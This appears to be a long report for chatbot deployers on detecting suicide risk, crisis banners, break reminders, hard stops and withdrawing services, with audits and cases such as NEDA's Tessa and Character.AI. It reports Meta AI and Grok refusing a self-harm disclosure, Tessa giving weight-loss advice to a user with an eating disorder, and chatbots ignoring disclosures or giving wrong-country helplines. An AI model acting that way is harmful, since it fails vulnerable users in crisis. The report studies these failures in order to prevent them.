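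In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the model still offered crisis resources. One user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not react, but the model understood the code and responded. The three cases in which the model offered no crisis resources all involved self-injury without confirmed suicidal thoughts. In one, an ambiguous abbreviation came up at the end of the conversation. In another, the model persuaded the user to contact someone but did not give a helpline. In the third, the user had received resources a week earlier and later wrote that the urge to self-injure had passed.

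Slingshot's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, so this figure understates how often the model failed people who needed help. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the model failed in three, or 3.75%. This is still a good result and suggests that Ash's two protections do not usually fail together.

The audit suggests that the classifier performed less well. Psychologists also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations, without knowing how the automated systems had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. If that 1% held for all 20,000, there would have been about 200 such conversations. The classifier missed at least 80, so it would have caught no more than 60%. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate. The true total could easily be twice as high, in which case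 the classifier could have caught up to about 80%.

The judge may also have missed cases. Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out in *Chatbot Safety* that the number of missed cases is unknown, so the three failures are a minimum. The judge flagged all six cases in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%. Only six of its 11 flags in that sample were correct, a precision of about 54%. All six people received the crisis resources, but a sample of 600 with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 100 conversations in 20,000.

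All the conversations came from users who agreed to share their data for research, and people hiding a crisis may be less likely to agree. The audit also counted a case as handled if crisis resources appeared, whether or not the person used them.

### Safety summaries

Warning signs can also be spread across separate chats. The user with the dog might express despair on Monday and open a new chat on Thursday to ask about the registration. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and the software gives them to ChatGPT when they are relevant to a serious concern in a later conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the summaries as separate from ChatGPT's general memory and limited to rare cases of high risk.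 OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time" but has not said how long.

The company also trained ChatGPT to make better use of context. It reported that, with both changes, safe-response performance improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The summaries matter mainly across separate conversations, because within a single conversation the model can usually read the earlier messages.

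OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so the absolute gains are unknown. If these are relative gains in the share of safe responses, the model must have started at no more than 67% in long conversations and 72% across separate ones, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The test cases were deliberately difficult. The announcement also omits the number of test conversations, the margin of error, and how often the system wrote a summary about someone who was not at risk.

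An error in a summary, such as a false note about a suicide plan, could do lasting harm by influencing several later conversations. A false flag on one message may only lead to an unnecessary banner. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries rarely disrupt ordinary conversations. That test would not show much about the few people whose summaries were wrong.

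### Indirect language, other languages and voice

Much of this evidence comes from written English. *EMPATH* (2026), a set of tests for emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, notes that idioms and indirect expressions of distress differ substantially from those in English. A literal translation may make an everyday complaint sound alarming or an expression of serious distress sound harmless.

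A model that performs poorly in another language can seem cautious because it flags too many conversations. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested several models on calls in Levantine Arabic, and some marked every call, or nearly every call, as at risk. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but can't distinguish the people at risk from everyone else. Translating the calls into English could preserve performance, which may let a small service use existing English classifiers, though the researchers want this confirmed on other data. A deployer should measure recall and precision separately in each language it offers, using cases written by native speakers.

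Speech adds further sources of error. If the service converts speech to text before classifying it, a transcription mistake can remove the one word that signalled risk, and crying, slurring or a long silence may not appear in the text at all. A classifier could analyse the sound directly, but accents, illness and cheap microphones would then cause new false flags. Until there is good evidence that such systems work, letting users request spoken help at any time is a useful precaution.

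Fiction is hard for a different reason, since the words may be the same whether a character or the user is in despair. The classifier can look for signs that the story is now about the user, such as a switch to the user's real name, job or family. If the signs are unclear, the system should choose a response that does little harm if the user is only writing fiction. A novelist can ignore a banner or answer a short question from the model, but a call to a family member is harder to undo.

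### Monitoring and privacy

Detecting risk requires software to examine what people write in some of their most private moments. Automated risk scoring adds little intrusion by itself, because the service must process each message anyway to reply. The intrusion grows when the service keeps the score, lets an employee read the conversation or tells someone else about it.

The Lawrence Journal-World reports that students in the Kansas district have sued over Gaggle's school monitoring, claiming that its scanning amounts to illegal searches. Their claim does not apply as directly to chatbots, because US constitutional limits on searches bind public schools but not private companies. The digital rights group EFF objects that Gaggle claims to have saved thousands of lives by a measure of its own design but keeps the workings of its system secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the benefit justifies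 the surveillance. This objection applies more readily to chatbots, at least when a company publishes neither the precision nor the recall of its risk detection.

Privacy and detection can conflict. A service that deleted each risk score immediately could not have detected the pattern in Adam Raine's flags. A reasonable compromise is to store dates and risk levels without the messages, delete these records after a published period and bar their use for advertising or general personalisation. Safety summaries contain more information than these records, so there is a stronger case for letting users see and correct them. OpenAI did not mention a way to do either in its announcement.

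Risk checks can also run locally. The Mila classifier is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a deployer can check replies without sending conversations to another company. The Arabic helpline researchers likewise kept their whole system inside the crisis service so that no raw recordings left it.

Secrecy about monitoring may eventually make detection worse. Farinhas and colleagues warn that treating every emotional statement as dangerous can make people less willing to disclose. Learning that a stranger has read their conversation could have the same effect. If users start avoiding certain words, the classifier will miss the messages that are most important to catch. A deployer should therefore explain in a sentence or two, before any crisis, what its software flags, whether an employee may read a flagged conversation and who else might be told about it.

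## Showing warnings, crisis information and break reminders

A deployer can explain its monitoring in a warning that is always on the screen. Three other notices appear only at certain moments: reminders that the chatbot is not human, crisis banners and prompts to take a break.

### Standing warnings

A standing warning appears without a trigger, usually near the box where the user types. According to Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment of the chatbot's risks for teenagers, a line below every chat reminds users that Claude can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. A screenshot published by WUWM (2026) shows a notice on ChatGPT's home screen that users are messaging an AI chatbot and agreeing to its terms.

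Notices like these deal with accuracy and legal terms, which are not what a person in distress most needs to know. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to stop people from treating a chatbot as a person, because the tendency is so strong. Good experiences with a chatbot on other tasks also weaken the warning. Saltz and Leibowicz describe an earlier Common Sense Media assessment that found teenagers may trust a chatbot's mental health advice because it did well on their homework.

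A disclaimer does not make up for a bad reply either. For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a London reporter named Hart told several chatbots in late 2025 that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. The companion app Replika carries disclaimers that it cannot provide medical or crisis support, but his new Replika companion ignored the disclosure and told him that it liked its name. It gave him British helplines only when he asked again.

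A better standing warning might read: "This is an AI and it can be wrong. It can't call for help, and nobody reads this chat as it happens. To reach a person, tap Help." The second sentence has to match the service, so a company that sends flagged chats to reviewers or alerts parents would need different wording. The Help button is probably more useful than the wording, because people soon stop reading a line they see every day but can still use the button when they need it.

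### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Chatbots usually show these reminders at set intervals. In New York, a companion chatbot must say at least once every three hours that it is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion", as Higley (2026) explains in *Ask the expert*. Lawmakers hope that people who remember this will become less dependent on the chatbot.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute that reasoning in an opinion paper published in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. Several studies have found that people attached to a chatbot already know it is a machine. Many confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding in a companion tends to deepen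 attachment. Reminders meant to weaken this attachment could therefore strengthen it. They could also sadden people whose only companion is the chatbot.

The two researchers worry most that an isolated person who is told the companion cannot be reached in this reality may think about suicide as a way to join it. Campos-Castillo notes that one young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to join the chatbot in a final message. This is evidence that the wish occurs, but not that a reminder can cause it. Research supports the claim that users already know they are talking to a machine, but the claim that reminders could lead to suicidal thoughts is an inference. Both researchers want studies of when to show reminders and when to pause them.

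Others want more reminders. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has experienced suicidal thoughts herself, told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that a chatbot should state that it is a machine every time a user mentions suicidal thoughts. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some users do not know that chatbots are not real, and that researchers at the university think reminders within the chat could help.

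The two sides differ most over timing. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is riskiest when a lonely person is looking for support, while Whiteside wants one at that moment. But her suggested replies always follow the reminder by mentioning human connection, asking whom the user could talk to or offering to connect them with 988. The reminder that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear takes away a companion without directing the user to anyone else.

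A deployer can respect both arguments by giving plain reminders when the conversation is calm. In a crisis, the model can give being an AI as the reason to involve someone else: "I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you tonight. Who could be?" If the law permits, the software should hold back timed reminders until the crisis has passed, because one might otherwise appear seconds after a disclosure. The model should still answer truthfully whenever someone asks what it is.

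The chatbot's messages between reminders probably matter more than the reminders themselves. A notice every three hours can do little to counter a character that professes love in every other message. Google has tried to prevent such messages to younger users by stopping Gemini from claiming to be human, simulating intimacy or expressing needs. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude responded well when a tester called it a close friend. It explained why it could not be one and asked whether there were people in the tester's life who could be.

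### What crisis banners offer

A crisis banner appears when a classifier's risk score crosses the deployer's threshold. Claude's banner offers helplines and a digital safety plan, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The software selects helplines by the user's location from ThroughLine's verified directory, which covers more than 170 countries. In the United States, users can call or text 988 without leaving the app.

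The safety plan comes from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. It takes about five minutes to complete and covers largely the same topics as a plan written with a clinician. It is available in nine languages and needs no account. Koko receives nothing from the Claude conversation, which protects privacy but means the user has to start from the beginning.

Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier, but the banner tends to appear when they feel worse. A deployer could offer the plan again the next day. Evidence for plans that clinicians and patients write together may not apply to a form that someone fills in alone.

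ChatGPT also uses ThroughLine's directory. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes one-click access to local helplines and small messages such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". The user's words or a web page they open in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can trigger these messages. According to the same guidance, people who need medical care for an injury should call emergency services instead of a crisis line. A banner should explain this too.

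*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a two-level design that Google introduced for Gemini in April 2026. If a conversation suggests that someone needs mental health information, Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel. If the conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini shows a simpler panel from which the user can call, text, chat or open the helpline's website with one touch. That option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

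Users can dismiss Claude's banner, and it will not return for about two hours. This spares a novelist writing about suicide from repeated interruptions, but suicidal thoughts can intensify within that time. Someone who dismisses the banner after a vague remark might describe a plan an hour later and see no second banner. A deployer could avoid this by shrinking a dismissed banner to a small button and restoring the full banner whenever the risk score rises.

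### When the banner disappears

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) includes a revealing test of a banner. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer tool that, among other things, advises people how urgently to see a clinician. The researchers wrote short patient descriptions, called vignettes, and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

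The banner linking to 988 appeared for only four of the fourteen vignettes that described suicidal thoughts. None of the 160 responses to the other ten showed it, so it appeared in at most 64 of the 224 responses (29%).

One pair of vignettes described a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and was seeking help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, although he was in just as much danger. In both versions ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers considered acceptable, so the model identified his need for care even when the interface offered no helpline.

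The banner also appeared less often when the danger was greater. It appeared for only one of the six vignettes that described active suicidal thoughts with a specific method, and more often when the patient had not thought about how to act.

The study does not explain the pattern. Several lines of reassuring numbers may have made the model give less weight to the one sentence about suicide, or the classifier may have treated the message as a purely medical question. Fourteen invented cases also cannot give a reliable estimate of the rate among real users. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. The researchers tested the service at one point in time and made it choose one of four levels of urgency, which most users would not do. According to Medical Brief, OpenAI responded that it continuously updates and refines the model.

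None of these limits explains the result for the 27-year-old, because the two versions differed only in the laboratory results. Deployers can test for the same fault by adding harmless material, such as blood results or a homework question, to messages that reliably trigger the banner and checking that it still appears.

### Helplines for the right country

Even a timely banner can be useless if it gives a helpline number that does not work where the user lives. In Hart's London test, only ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable British helplines straight away.

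| Service | First response in London | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct UK helplines | Also correct for other countries when he changed his apparent location |
| Character.AI, Claude, DeepSeek | US helplines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location | Suitable help once he gave his location |
| Meta AI | Repeated refusals | Florida resources after he removed the mention of self-harm; local help after Meta fixed what it called a technical glitch |
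| Grok | Refusal, with a link to an international suicide prevention body | Useful help once he gave his location, but sometimes a request to subscribe |
| Ash | The US number 988 | Weeks later, the same wrong number in the reply and correct UK help in a pop-up |

The table comes from one reporter sending much the same message to each service, so it illustrates types of failure and does not give current failure rates. Anthropic has since described location-based helplines in Claude's banner, and Character.AI told Hart that it was extending its safety features internationally. Larger tests have also found problems. One, reported by Scienceline, assessed how 29 chatbots responded to rising suicide risk and rated 15 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate.

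Showing a user the wrong crisis number can harm them as well as waste their time. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that unsuitable resources could leave someone "even more dejected and hopeless". Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at the health company Wayhaven, warned that people in acute distress may not be able to work around the problem and may give up. She recommends showing a few local options that the user can tap, with a choice of phone, text and chat.

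Meta AI and Claude could both identify Hart's location when he asked, so missing data was not always the cause. A service that does not know where the user is should ask before giving a number. Location inferred from the internet connection can also be wrong, because a *VPN*, software that routes the connection through another place, can make someone in Leeds appear to be in Chicago. The banner should therefore show the assumed country and let the user change it.

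In Ash's second response, the model recommended an American helpline while the interface showed a British one. The simplest remedy is to give the model the same verified helplines that the banner will show.

### Whether people follow the banner

A banner helps only if the user notices and taps it, a person answers, and the conversation does some good. The evidence is best for the last step. OpenAI and Anthropic both point to research showing that crisis counselling reduces distress. Neither company's guidance gives the share of users who tap the banner or reach a counsellor, so there is little public data on the steps that designers control most directly.

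Surveys are only a rough substitute. In one reported by Hepburn, 41% of young people who had used generative AI for mental health did not recall being encouraged to seek professional help. Some of them may not have needed a referral, and others may have forgotten one. The survey also does not show how many of the rest sought help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) likewise describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to resources.

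Even if companies published tap rates, the figures could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 people see a banner and, at a precision of 4%, 40 of them are at risk. If 20 people tap it, the overall rate is 2%:

*20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%*

Anywhere from none to half of the people who needed the banner used it, depending on how many of the 20 were at risk rather than merely curious. A company therefore has to report taps separately for high-risk and low-risk conversations. It also needs to know how many calls connected, and helplines could count these without recording names.

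Research on referrals outside chatbots gives some reason to connect users to help as directly as possible. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A button that starts a call is less direct than a warm handoff, but it is easier for the user than copying down a number.

Companies could learn more by randomly assigning users to different banner designs, all of which offer help. One banner might show only a phone number, while another has call and text buttons and a short explanation of what happens on a call. The explanation could matter because some people avoid helplines for fear that the police will get involved. Companies should truthfully explain that calls are generally confidential, but that a helpline may involve emergency services if it believes someone is in immediate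 danger.

Better banners would also send more people to helplines that are sometimes busy. Google's charitable arm has pledged $30 million over three years to expand helplines' capacity. A banner should include a second option in case nobody answers the first.

### A banner for a user in the United Kingdom

Suppose a woman in Leeds is using a companion app on her phone at one in the morning. She writes, "They'd all manage fine without me. I don't want to wake up tomorrow." The model asks her directly about suicidal thoughts, and the interface shows this banner:

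> You can talk to a person now. Samaritans is free and open 24 hours a day.
>
> [Call 116 123] [Text a UK helpline] [Make a safety plan]
>
> If you're hurt, or might act on these thoughts now, call 999.
>
> This app can't call anyone for you. Not in the UK? [Change country]

The Samaritans number and hours come from *Fake Friend* (2025), a report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Samaritans also answers emails, but a reply can take several days, so a crisis banner should not offer email. The text button has to open a separate British service that the deployer has verified. The banner uses the app's own plain voice, because a message from the companion character could seem like part of the story.

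Before release, the deployer should run these checks on the finished product:

| Check | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The number works | Call from a UK mobile and a landline, by agreement with the helpline, and repeat on a fixed schedule |
| The country is right | Test in the UK, while travelling and through a VPN, and try the button that changes country |
| One tap starts a call or text | Press every button on each type of phone; on a computer, check that the number is large and that web chat opens |
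| It is visible on a phone | Use the smallest screen, with the keyboard open and the text at its largest, then repeat with a screen reader |
| It works in voice mode | Speak the disclosure and confirm that the service offers help aloud and can open a call |
| It returns when risk returns | Dismiss it, send harmless messages, then disclose something more serious |
| It survives unrelated text | Add medical results or homework to a message that normally triggers it |
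| Account limits do not block it | Use up the message allowance before making the disclosure |

### Prompts to take a break

Break prompts usually appear when a session runs long. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. They could plausibly help because safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and hours with a chatbot can displace sleep and time with other people. But there is little direct evidence that they prevent self-harm. UBC News reports that some users reduced their reliance on chatbots by writing, drawing, gaming or taking up other hobbies. Real-world relationships helped most for users who had formed an emotional attachment. A prompt that suggests messaging a friend is therefore more promising than one that only mentions how much time has passed.

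The model can undo the effect of a break reminder by asking another question. Common Sense Media found that Claude asked another question in the vast majority of exchanges, including sensitive ones where it should have aimed to move the person quickly to human help. A deployer should have the model bring the conversation to a close when the interface suggests a break.

Someone who returns from a break to a new chat could also lose the protection that their earlier messages provided. In the same assessment, testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat, and Claude refused to give them detailed information about harmful substances, but they could get it by opening a new chat. The service should invite users back to the same conversation or carry the warning signs into the next one.

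The timing of break reminders matters most for someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, because a suggestion to step away could leave that person alone at the worst moment. Whenever the risk score is high, the software should suppress the ordinary break reminder, show the crisis banner and let the model keep talking while the user contacts someone.

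## Interrupting a conversation or withdrawing a service

A user can ignore a banner or a break reminder, so a deployer sometimes has to stop the chatbot from doing something whether or not the user agrees. The table lists the main ways to do this, ordered by how much each takes away from the user.

| Interruption | Trigger | Benefit | Cost | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one reply | A check finds encouragement of self-harm in the reply | The user never sees it | A false flag replaces a good answer | The chat continues with a new, checked reply |
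| Pass the chat to a safer model | The risk score rises, or the first model fails | The user can keep talking | The tone changes, and context may go missing | The first model returns once the risk has passed |
| Leave a role-play | The user may be speaking for themselves | The fiction can no longer endorse death | The user may feel rejected | The user can start a different story later |
| Hard stop | Replacement replies also fail | The model can do no more harm in that chat | A person in crisis may have nobody to talk to | A new chat opens with crisis help and carries over the warning signs |
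| Compulsory pause | Hours of harmful or compulsive use, with no sign of immediate danger | It breaks the pattern | The user loses support for a fixed time | The pause ends at a stated time, and crisis help stays open |
| Restrict the account | Warning signs recur across several chats | Protection lasts beyond one conversation | An error lasts too, and the user may open a new account | A person reviews appeals, and the restriction has an end date |
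| Close a feature to minors | The feature itself is unsafe for them | It removes the exposure | Some lose a source of comfort, and age checks make errors | Users get notice, their old chats and a way to correct their age |
| Withdraw the product | The deployer cannot contain a serious fault | It protects every user | Every user loses the service | The deployer tests a repaired version, or sends users to a working alternative |

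A user in greater danger does not necessarily need a more severe interruption. Someone who is about to act may need the service to block a single bad reply and connect them to a human helper. A compulsory pause would be one of the worst responses, because suicidal thoughts can peak and pass within hours.

### The dispute over hard stops

The argument for stopping is that a model that sometimes makes errors will eventually make one with someone at risk. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes a test of three models on more than 2,000 messages. The models were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis explicitly, but a "non-negligible" share of replies about self-harm and suicidal thoughts was still inappropriate or harmful. A fixed referral, by contrast, cannot endorse a plan or describe a method. Safeguards can also weaken in long chats, so continuing may become more dangerous as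 the person gets worse.

The opposing argument is that ending the chat abandons someone in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a system which immediately ends the conversation and displays a crisis number may not give adequate support by clinical standards, because how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. Research on human care suggests that asking people about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. In a review of nearly 50 years of studies, interventions that addressed suicide directly worked more consistently than those that avoided it. But these findings come from care by people, so they are weaker evidence for having a chatbot continue the conversation.

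Much of the disagreement arises because "stopping" can mean either blocking harmful output or ending the conversation. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist whom Frances interviewed, wants hard stops on encouraging harm and says that chatbots must block the path to a suicide method every time. But her suggested reply to someone in acute crisis continues the conversation, offering to connect the person with 988 and to share calming steps while they are on the line.

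That leaves the question of whether a model that has just failed should go on writing. It doesn't have to, because the interface can maintain contact using text that clinicians wrote in advance. For a user in the United States, it might show this:

> This chat has stopped writing replies, but you can still get help here.
>
> [Call 988] [Text 988] [Write to someone I trust]
>
> If you might act on these thoughts now, call 911.

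Fixed text isn't tailored to what the person says, and it may feel cold. But it avoids the risk of a generated reply agreeing that their family would be better off without them, and it gives them something to do next.

### Whether models invite people to keep talking

Two studies have measured how often models keep a crisis conversation open. Both used the same five criteria from clinicians: naming the danger, showing empathy, encouraging the person to seek help, giving a specific resource and inviting them to say more.

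*Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested six models with single messages that would each have obliged a therapist to assess the danger before continuing. The messages were about suicide, violence, abuse or psychosis. Claude 3.7 and Grok invited the person to keep talking in 83% of their replies. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 never did. The paper gives the Grok version as Grok 3 in some places and Grok 4 in others.

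A model can continue a conversation without directing the person to help. Grok gave no specific resource in any reply, while DeepSeek gave one in 83%. When one message clearly expressed suicidal intent, GPT-4.1 said it could not offer the support the person needed and told them to talk to someone else. Grok asked what had been weighing on them but gave no helpline. Claude gave several numbers and also asked whether they wanted to say more.

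The percentages are less reliable than they appear. The researchers report 30 responses per model, but their scores for individual behaviours are all sixths, such as 0.83 and 0.67, so each may be based on only six replies. If so, a model that never invited further talk in the test might still do so up to 46% of the time. The researchers also opened a new session for every message, so they did not test what happens as warning signs accumulate.

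Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, but on only one model, OLMo-2-32b, whose developer has published its training data and code. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client made seven statements, each revealing one new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The therapists and trainees put the statements into their own words and judged every reply, making 829 judgements in total.

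The model invited further discussion in only 14% of its replies. As the conversation went on, it became more likely to name the danger but less likely to invite discussion. When the client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but gave a specific resource only 41% of the time.

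The study cannot show that risk caused this withdrawal, because every turn added a risk factor and so made the conversation both longer and more worrying. A comparison with seven harmless statements would have helped to separate the effect of risk from that of length. Omitting an invitation is also milder than ending the conversation, since the client could keep writing and the model would still answer.

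Both studies tested models that are now old, so their results may not hold for current ones. OpenAI published a sample GPT-5 reply to a frightened, delusional user that suggests outside help, includes the words "Let's keep talking" and ends with a question. The sample shows how OpenAI wants the model to respond, but not how often it does so. Anthropic's multi-turn tests penalise over-refusal, but their results do not separately measure invitations to keep talking. Newer models may well be better at staying in the conversation, but measuring any improvement would require repeating the two studies with them.

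The repeat would have to use real exchanges. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that pasting a client's earlier messages into one prompt differs in several ways from holding a conversation. For example, the prompt may leave out the model's own earlier replies.

### The withdrawal of Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, withdrew its chatbot Tessa in May 2023. NEDA had run a human helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. KFF Health News reported that the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and that some people waited six to 11 days for an answer. NEDA decided to close the helpline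 and offer Tessa instead.

Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. Eating disorder experts designed it, and in a trial with more than 700 volunteers, published in 2021, it appeared to reduce eating disorders in the short term. But one of its designers said it did not offer open-ended listening, as the helpline did. When a helpline volunteer tried some of the questions callers often asked, Tessa gave her unrelated links.

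Then a user named Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice even after she said she had an eating disorder. According to Gizmodo, a NEDA vice-president publicly called her account "a flat out lie" but, after seeing screenshots, apologised briefly and deleted the comments. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

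NEDA was right to withdraw Tessa quickly, because it was giving dangerous advice to the people it was supposed to protect. But NEDA should not have closed its human helpline before the replacement had been shown to work. VentureBeat reported that 5,289 people had used Tessa, while the helpline had been serving about 1,300 people a week on average. Social Care Today's *National Eating Disorder Association chatbot axed over harmful advice* (2023) says that NEDA directed people to other resources. There is no public record of how many people reached those resources or what happened to those who didn't.

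### Character.AI's restriction on teenagers

Character.AI gave its users more warning. On 29 October 2025, after lawsuits including Megan Garcia's, it announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

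The company said it was responding to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the relationship with the chatbot is itself harmful, blocking bad replies will not be enough. The gradual limit gave attached users time to adjust, but it also meant that for almost four more weeks children could keep using a feature the company had decided to close to them.

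Teenagers could still read their old chats and make images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character.AI later gave them "Stories", in which they choose a path through a structured plot. This keeps some of the creative appeal without open-ended conversation. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates were unconvinced.

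Some users grieved when they lost access to their chatbots. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the bots, and a teenager who had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. Another user wrote about crying for days.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar reactions to age limits and outages on companion apps. They studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user said that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Another had a panic attack when they found a site unavailable. But some users supported sensible limits for younger people and objected only to losing everything at once.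 These accounts show that withdrawal can cause distress, but not how common that distress is, because people with strong feelings are more likely to post.

They also don't show whether the restriction prevented self-harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow the teenagers who lost access and see whether they turned to people, another companion app or nobody. Some teenagers never stopped using the service. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users can easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get in.

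Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). According to Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, someone has bid $10 million for the app and the record of what its users wrote, and the deal depends on transferring that record without asking users for permission again. Teenagers may have told the app's characters things they had told no one else. A plan for closing a service should therefore let users save and delete their conversations before anyone can sell them.

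### How services check age

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. A service can also estimate age from behaviour. Character.AI at first looked at which characters a person chose. Its later system, described in Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, combines the company's own model with outside tools such as Persona. OpenAI's teen accounts also rely on an estimate, according to *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026). The strictest checks require an identity document or a face scan.

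Estimates fail in both directions. Suppose that a service has 20 million users, of whom two million are under 18. Its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It then misses 200,000 children and restricts 900,000 adults:

*Share of restricted users who are adults = 900,000 ÷ (1,800,000 + 900,000) ≈ 33%*

These error rates are hypothetical, but as with risk flags, a small error rate in the larger group affects many people. Mistakes are also likely to be most common near the age cutoff, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may write about similar things.

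An adult mistaken for a minor can usually correct the error by proving their age, but asking for proof can drive users away. One user in the Reddit study left a platform that asked to verify their face, because they feared that hackers might get the data or that someone might identify them. A person who chose the chatbot because it seemed anonymous may also leave. The service should never demand proof of age during a crisis.

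Koh argues that governments should make age checks compulsory. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) lists age verification and blanket bans among the ineffective approaches that lawmakers have borrowed from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against specific harms. A deployer can avoid part of this dispute by banning the chatbot from encouraging self-harm with any user, whatever their age. Joshua Enneking was 26, so age checks would not have protected him. Age checks are more useful for deciding who may use features such as romantic role-play, where an error would not remove the ban on encouraging self-harm.

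### Deciding what to stop

A deployer should decide separately whether the model may send a reply and whether the service should stay in contact with the person. It can be right to block the reply and still stay in contact.

1. **Check the reply.** If it encourages self-harm in any way, block it, however low the user's own risk score is.
2. **Replace it.** Have a safer model write a new reply, drop any role-play and check the result. If that fails too, stop generating text and show the fixed crisis page.
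3. **Ask whether the person may be in danger now.** If they may be, or if it is unclear, keep the contact open. Suspend pauses, message limits and age checks, and help them reach a person.
4. **Respond to repeated requests for means.** Refuse them in every chat on the account, and carry the warning signs forward. Do not punish the user by removing access to crisis help.
5. **End the contact only when it is safe to do so.** The user may have reached a human helper or chosen to leave, or there may be no sign of current danger. Explain what is closing, for how long and how to appeal.
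6. **Look for the same failure in other conversations.** If it recurs and a repair does not work, close the feature, or the whole product if the fault is everywhere. When the output is dangerous, turn off the model at once but leave the crisis page running. When the main hazard is attachment, give notice, reduce use gradually and have human support ready before the last chat ends.

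## Alerting a trusted contact or emergency services

A crisis page relies on the user to contact someone, and some people never do. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, had left her job and was looking for another. In the autumn of 2024, her parents attributed her anxiety and poor sleep to worry about the future. After she died by suicide in February 2025, the US public broadcaster NPR reports, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist called Harry. Her human therapist had not known that she was suicidal, and neither her parents nor her friend had known how much pain she was in.

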